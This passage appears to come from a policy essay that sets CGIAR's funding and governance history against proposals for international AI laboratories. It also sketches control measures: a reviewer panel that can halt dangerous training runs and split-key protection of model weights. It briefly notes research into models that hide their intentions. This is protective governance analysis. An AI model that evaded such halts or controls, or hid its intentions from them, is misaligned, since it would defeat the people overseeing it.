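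### The loss of American money

In mid-2024 CGIAR hoped to raise $1.4 billion a year by 2027, up from about $1 billion. CGIAR (2024) also warned that it relied on too few donors, since five had given 55 percent of contributions to its most flexible fund in 2023.

Early in 2025 the Trump administration froze American development spending, and it later dismantled USAID. Other donors were cutting back too. Alcorn's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* reports that CIMMYT lost roughly 40 percent of its budget, about $80 million, and that its leaders warned it might not survive another year without new funding. The freeze also affected American universities, where all but one of 17 federally funded farm research laboratories were ordered to stop work, according to the Pulitzer Center. The soybean laboratory in Illinois laid off 30 people. IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025)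 describes scientists at a CGIAR conference that April asking in private what would happen if aid could no longer support their work.

CIMMYT's figures imply a budget of about $200 million. To replace the lost money for one year, it would have needed a reserve of $80 million, which it could have built in eight years by saving 5 percent of its budget each year. Donors seldom like their grants to sit in a bank, but a charter can require a reserve.

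By June 2026 CGIAR's central office was smaller and its income was still uncertain. CGIAR reports that it cut the business side of the office by 13 percent in 2024 and by another 20 percent in 2025, or about 30 percent in all. Even the pooled fund's budget, which CGIAR approved in December 2025, covers only two years and can be revised after one (CGIAR 2025). The United States still had a vote on the council in June 2026.

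That month two groups of long-standing supporters, one American and one Australian, called for a much leaner system. Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) recommends that donors give at least 75 percent of their contributions as general support. Only about a third now goes to the network as a whole or its agreed programmes. The paper also recommends replacing the headquarters in southern France with a small team based at the centres, and considering a merger for any centre with a budget below $50 million. It proposes one main goal, sustainable growth in farm productivity, in place of five "impact areas" covering 13 concepts. CGIAR's chief executive, Ismahane Elouafi, has also called for a system that is "smaller in bureaucracy", according to Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural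 research for a more food secure world* (2026).

The diagnosis fits McCalla's history well, but the proposed small coordinating team could not order the mergers that the two groups recommend, any more than the old chairs could. It is also unclear why donors who have preferred tied grants for twenty years would now give three-quarters of their money without conditions.

### Whose agenda?

Critics have a more basic objection to CGIAR than its bureaucracy. Historians such as John Perkins and Nick Cullather see the Green Revolution as partly a Cold War project. In this account, which Lorek and Curry summarise, American foundations and officials wanted to contain rural unrest in Asia and Latin America, and chose methods that suited large agricultural companies. Promoting new seed, fertiliser and machines let them avoid awkward questions about who owned the land, but these methods poorly suited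 the most marginal farmers.

Lorek and Curry accept much of this but think it leaves out the countries where the centres worked. Indira Gandhi welcomed ICRISAT, the centre for dry tropical crops, to India when anti-American feeling was at its height, because she could present it as international and use it for her own national plans. Mexican scientists and politicians helped shape CIMMYT. Governments in the South could also reject proposals. When reviewers proposed in 2003 to move ICRISAT's headquarters and most of its work to Africa, India and others objected, and CGIAR set up two task forces instead.

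Government representation does not guarantee that farmers are represented, however. In Central America, bean breeders looked for one ideal high-yielding type, while families ate many kinds of bean and grew them in very different fields. Until the 1990s, CGIAR's West African rice centre kept working on the rice areas that colonial governments had marked out, and served European commercial interests more than local farmers. In June 2026 the council's 24 listed voting members were governments, regional groups of countries, development banks, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation, with no farmers' organisations among them.

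The critique is more convincing about who chose the research problems than about what the research achieved. The measured gains in yield and income stand even if donors paid for wheat research because they feared revolution. But donors' motives do affect how long funding lasts, as the fall in farm aid after the Cold War suggests. Several governments now fund AI models because they fear dependence on American or Chinese companies. If that fear fades, they may cut funding for models people still rely on, such as a public Quechua model used by a nurse.

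### How public AI is paid for

No public AI programme yet has the kind of core funding that CGIAR had in the 1970s. OpenEuroLLM is a three-year project that began in February 2025 with a budget of 37.4 million euros, partly from the European Union. Portugal started Amália with money from a temporary recovery plan and has announced only about 27 percent of the original sum for 2027. National supercomputing centres are more permanent, but they usually grant computing time project by project, so a team may have no assurance of access after its current project ends.

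Current AI, the non-profit fund that France started, most resembles CGIAR's founding group of donors, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations have joined it. Stanciuc quotes its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, as saying its backers are "not investors, they're funders". They expect no profit, which should make long projects easier. But France's initial grant makes up roughly a quarter of the $400 million committed so far, so the fund could face CIMMYT's problem if the French government withdrew its support.

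An AI programme needs long-term funding for different things than a breeding programme does. Nobody should spend 21 years on one language model, but speech collections, testing teams and research into how models hide their intentions need steady money. A three-year grant will often end just as the staff have become good at the work.

### Proposals for an international laboratory

None of these programmes could pay for a public frontier model, so several groups have proposed that countries together build one, or at least a laboratory to study such models.

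The best-known proposal is modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could afford alone. Chatham House names the computer scientists Gary Marcus and Holger Hoos among the supporters of a "CERN for AI", along with Ian Hogarth, then chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Some supporters want it to build safer AI systems, while others would limit it to safety research, with its own data centres and tests and special access to the companies' best models.

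CERN's council gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority, so no single country can run it. Chatham House thinks this would also help keep companies from capturing an AI laboratory. It also lists serious objections. A safety laboratory without the strongest models would depend on companies for information and might struggle to hire people who want to work on those models. Access might require copying the companies' models, which adds a risk of theft. Many harms appear only when people use a system, so a central laboratory would not see them. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes a joint body harder to found than it was after 1945.

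An "Airbus for AI" would be a business. Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German venture to compete with American aircraft makers, using government loans that it repaid from sales. Supporters mostly want countries other than the United States and China to pool their money, chips and engineers, and sell a model that competes with the leading ones. The comparison is weak because Airbus took until 2003, 33 years, to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, and airlines keep planes for decades, while a language model may be out of date in a year. The countries funding the project would also want data centres on their own soil, as Airbus's partners wanted factories. Above all, a laboratory that depends on sales has the same reason as any company to release a model early.

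Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing one secure international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. This is the only one of the three designs that would end the competition rather than join it. It also needs the most agreement, since the United States and China would each have to shut down part of their own industry and trust the other to do the same. If the laboratory made a serious mistake, nobody else would have a comparable system to check it against.

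### What crop research never had to settle

CGIAR's history offers no model for an emergency halt. Breeders have stopped projects for lack of money or demand, but they have not had to stop one because another week of work might be dangerous. Donors could end a centre's work only by withholding money, which took two years in the case of ISNAR, while a large training run lasts a few months.

CERN's voting rule would be a poor way to stop a dangerous training run. CERN had 23 members when Chatham House described it, and with that membership eleven worried governments could not halt a run that the other twelve wanted. A panel of technical reviewers could act faster. Suppose five independent reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of noticing a real danger and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If three must object before training stops, the panel fails to stop about 6 percent of dangerous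 runs. If one objection is enough, it fails to stop only about one in 3,000, but it also interrupts about 23 percent of safe runs. The charter could combine the rules by letting any one reviewer stop training for two weeks and requiring three to extend the stop. Real reviewers share blind spots and would miss more dangers than these figures suggest, so the panel should include people who disagree with each other.

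The main risk to a seed bank is losing its collection, so it stores copies elsewhere. When war drove ICARDA, CGIAR's centre for dry areas, from its headquarters near Aleppo in Syria, it rebuilt its collection from duplicates it had stored in Norway. Dangerous model weights call for the opposite approach, because the main risk is theft and every extra copy increases it.

The host country is also a risk, because its police or army could seize the laboratory. The laboratory can encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among five member states, so that opening the file requires the parts held by at least three of them. This protects the stored copy but not a running model, because the computers need the decrypted weights to run it. The members would also need their own guards on the site and a power cutoff that the host cannot override.

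Wheat was easy to share between rivals because a good harvest in one country seldom threatened another, but a frontier model could help one member attack the rest. The members could share the model's benefits without sharing its weights, for example by giving each country an equal allowance of requests on the laboratory's servers and having the model refuse the same kinds of requests from everyone. They would still have to trust that no member was secretly training a similar model at home. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were in place.

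### Would it add to the race?

Governments would be discussing such a laboratory while people in the AI industry are asking for slower development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

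A public frontier laboratory could help control the pace of AI development. It would train officials who understand the technology, and its tests would be more credible than a company's tests of its own product. Because it would have no shareholders, it could more easily delay its own models, but doing so would do little to slow other developers. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A new laboratory that raced to catch up would speed other developers up, because it would bid for the same chips and engineers and give the leaders another rival.

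The public laboratory should therefore start by studying the safety of other developers' models, which adds little to the race. Governments could require companies to give it access. It could also build the secure site, hire the reviewers and practise on smaller models. It should begin frontier training only under an agreement that holds the leading companies and states to the same limits. The laboratory might be years behind when such an agreement came, but that is a smaller risk than starting a publicly funded race and hoping to slow it later.

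### What a founding charter must fix

CGIAR's founders left open most questions about who held what power, and their successors spent decades trying to settle them. The table is a proposal for what an AI laboratory's charter should specify from the start.

| Decision | Evidence from crops | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, and what would end the work | Quality protein maize went on after its purpose had gone | One main aim, with written reasons to stop |
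| Share of flexible money | It let CIMMYT start its drought work | At least half, pledged for ten years |
| Dependence on one funder | CIMMYT lost about 40 percent of its budget | No funder above 20 percent, and a reserve |
| Who chooses the research | Scientists advised at first, and donors later chose more | A scientific committee whose members donors cannot remove |
| Who can merge or close a part | Nobody could, and the centres blocked most attempts | The board, by a two-thirds vote |
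| Whether users have a vote | Farmers' organisations had none in 2026 | Several seats for user groups, with paid staff |
| Where it is based | War drove ICARDA out of Syria | A host treaty and a rehearsed move |
| Who may halt training | None | Any one reviewer for two weeks, three for longer |
| Who guards the weights | None, since seed banks make extra copies | Very few copies, with a divided key |
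| What rival members receive | None for a hazardous product | Equal access to a hosted service |
| When frontier training may begin | None | Only under limits that bind other developers |

The numbers in the third column are debatable, but without numbers in the charter, each year's largest funder would decide that year's disputes. Members should be able to tighten a safety rule by simple majority but loosen one only by a much larger vote. Otherwise, a government rushing to respond to a rival's new model could remove the limits at the next meeting.

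The charter must also provide for the laboratory's closure. When ISNAR shut, CGIAR moved part of its programme to IFPRI, another CGIAR centre, and had to decide what to do with the rest of ISNAR's assets. A bankrupt AI laboratory could hold model weights that thieves and governments would want. The members should name a custodian in advance, decide which files the custodian must destroy, and set aside enough money at the start to pay for guards until that work is finished.
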